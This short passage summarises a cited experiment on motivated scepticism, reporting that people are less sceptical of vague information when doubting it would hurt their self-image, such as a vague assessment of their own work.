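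Receivers' self-image can also affect how sceptical they are. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) varied whether the hidden fact mattered to the receiver's self-image. Receivers were significantly less sceptical than in the neutral case when scepticism would have meant thinking worse of themselves, but no more sceptical when it would have flattered them. A person may therefore interpret a vague assessment of their own work more favourably than a vague reference for a stranger.
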